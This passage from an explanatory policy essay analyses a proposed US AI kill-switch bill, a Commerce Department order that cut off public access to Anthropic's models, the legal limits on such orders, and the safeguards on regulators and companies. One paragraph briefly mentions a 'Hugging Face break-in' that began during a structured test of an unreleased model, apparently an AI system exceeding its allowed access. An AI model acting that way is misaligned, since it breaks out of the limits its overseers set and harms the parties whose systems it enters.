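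The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no end date for an order, and defying one could cost up to $20 million a day, a little over a fifth of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the first half of 2026.

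The secretary could also target individual users. Companies would have to be able to suspend any account the secretary identified as posing a risk of breaking the law or the service's terms. An emergency order could include such suspensions, so a secretary might use a real incident as a pretext for cutting off critics.

A captured secretary could protect a favoured company by taking no action against it. Companies would report incidents to the department within 15 days, but the bill exempts their non-public information from disclosure laws. The secretary would have to report to Congress only after issuing an order. If an incident led to no order, outsiders might never learn that the secretary had ignored it.

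The bill may also miss automated research, because a company that kept its best model for its own research wouldn't be offering that model to anyone. The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, would probably fall outside it too, because it began in a structured test of an unreleased model. The secretary could extend the definitions by rule every year. That could close the gap, but it would also let a hostile secretary rewrite the limits on their own power.

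At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. In September, Senator John Kennedy tried to pass a separate Senate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Senator Rand Paul objected (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*).

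### Statutory authority, takings and free speech

An American agency can restrict a company only if a law gives it the power. In the Anthropic case, the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law's rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. Rozenshtein considers this a plausible basis for controlling a model's weights, the numbers that anyone with enough chips could use to run a copy. It is less clear that answering a foreigner's question is an export, because the user never receives the model.

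Harvard Law Review calls the order's legal support "novel and uncertain". The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has said that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, including Russia and China, but restricted foreigners of every nationality. A lawsuit challenged the order on 23 June, 11 days after Anthropic withdrew its models. A clear statute such as the AI Kill Switch Act would remove much of the doubt about the government's authority, which would make a misused order harder to challenge on that ground.

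The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. Courts usually treat limits on how owners use their property as regulation, and require payment only if the effects are severe. A cap that let companies sell their remaining compute to customers would therefore probably not count as a taking. Even a temporary pause might not, since in 2002 the Supreme Court declined to treat a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe as an automatic taking. Making companies hand over chips to outside researchers would be riskier, because in 2015 the Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop it made them set aside. The Court has also recognised trade secrets as property, so companies could claim compensation if a regulator published their methods.

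Free speech protections could limit some of these powers more than others. A cap on chip use that applies regardless of a model's output is easier to defend than an order that restricts a particular model's answers. Sanctions law exempts "informational materials", which include Fable and its answers, according to the June lawsuit. Companies might also object that a duty to publish their safety research compels them to speak. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects AI models. But in a 2024 case about the National Rifle Association, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies in order to suppress views the officials dislike. A company would still have to prove that officials had this motive, which is difficult if the order is secret.

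### Limits on the regulators

Sastry and colleagues recommend five guardrails:

- leave small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing alone;
- develop and use methods that protect privacy;
- control compute only for risks that justify acting before any harm occurs;
- review regularly which computing technologies need controls;
- give every control substantive and procedural safeguards.

The first protects most people from surveillance, because few people use compute on an industrial scale. It works less well as dangerous research becomes possible on fewer chips, and a regulator should have to justify each extension to smaller users. Amodei also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, in an essay published days before the order against his company, but he wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models based on outside assessments.

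If an emergency order lapsed after 14 days unless a court extended it, the burden would be on the government to show that the danger remained. Judges may know little about AI, but they can ask why a competitor with the same fault didn't receive an order. They could do this properly only if the government had to disclose how it treated similar incidents at other companies.

If a regulator published its decisions, others could make the same comparison. It could withhold technical details that would help attackers and still publish the rule it applied, the evidence it relied on and the date when the order ends. It should also publish its decisions not to act, perhaps after a delay, because inaction can favour a company as effectively as action. Having several auditors would help if different bodies appointed them, since three chosen by the same minister provide little more protection than one.

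Chan and colleagues also suggest strengthening oversight of the government with AI tools that help its branches check one another, public information about its AI systems, and timely access to AI for citizens who want to document or contest unlawful uses. These safeguards would matter most if officials had better AI than everyone else.

### If companies keep the decision

Letting companies allocate compute also concentrates power. A frontier company can move thousands of chips from safety research to capability research without holding a hearing, publishing its reasons or getting a court's permission. IFP warns that a company far ahead in automated research could gain great economic power or an advantage in hacking and persuasion. It argues that only democratically accountable leaders have the legitimacy to coordinate a shift of resources across companies and government agencies.

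Elections are a weak check on a single government decision about chips. A government also has police and an army, which a company lacks, and if it abuses its control over compute, it may control the prosecutors who could still charge a company for the same abuse. A government that captured the leading company would add that company's power to its own.

However, the government can intervene even without new laws. It stopped public access to Anthropic's best models with one letter under a law written mainly for other purposes. A new law could add to that power or limit it, depending on whether it also stopped the government from improvising with existing laws. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't stop the Commerce Department from sending another such letter.
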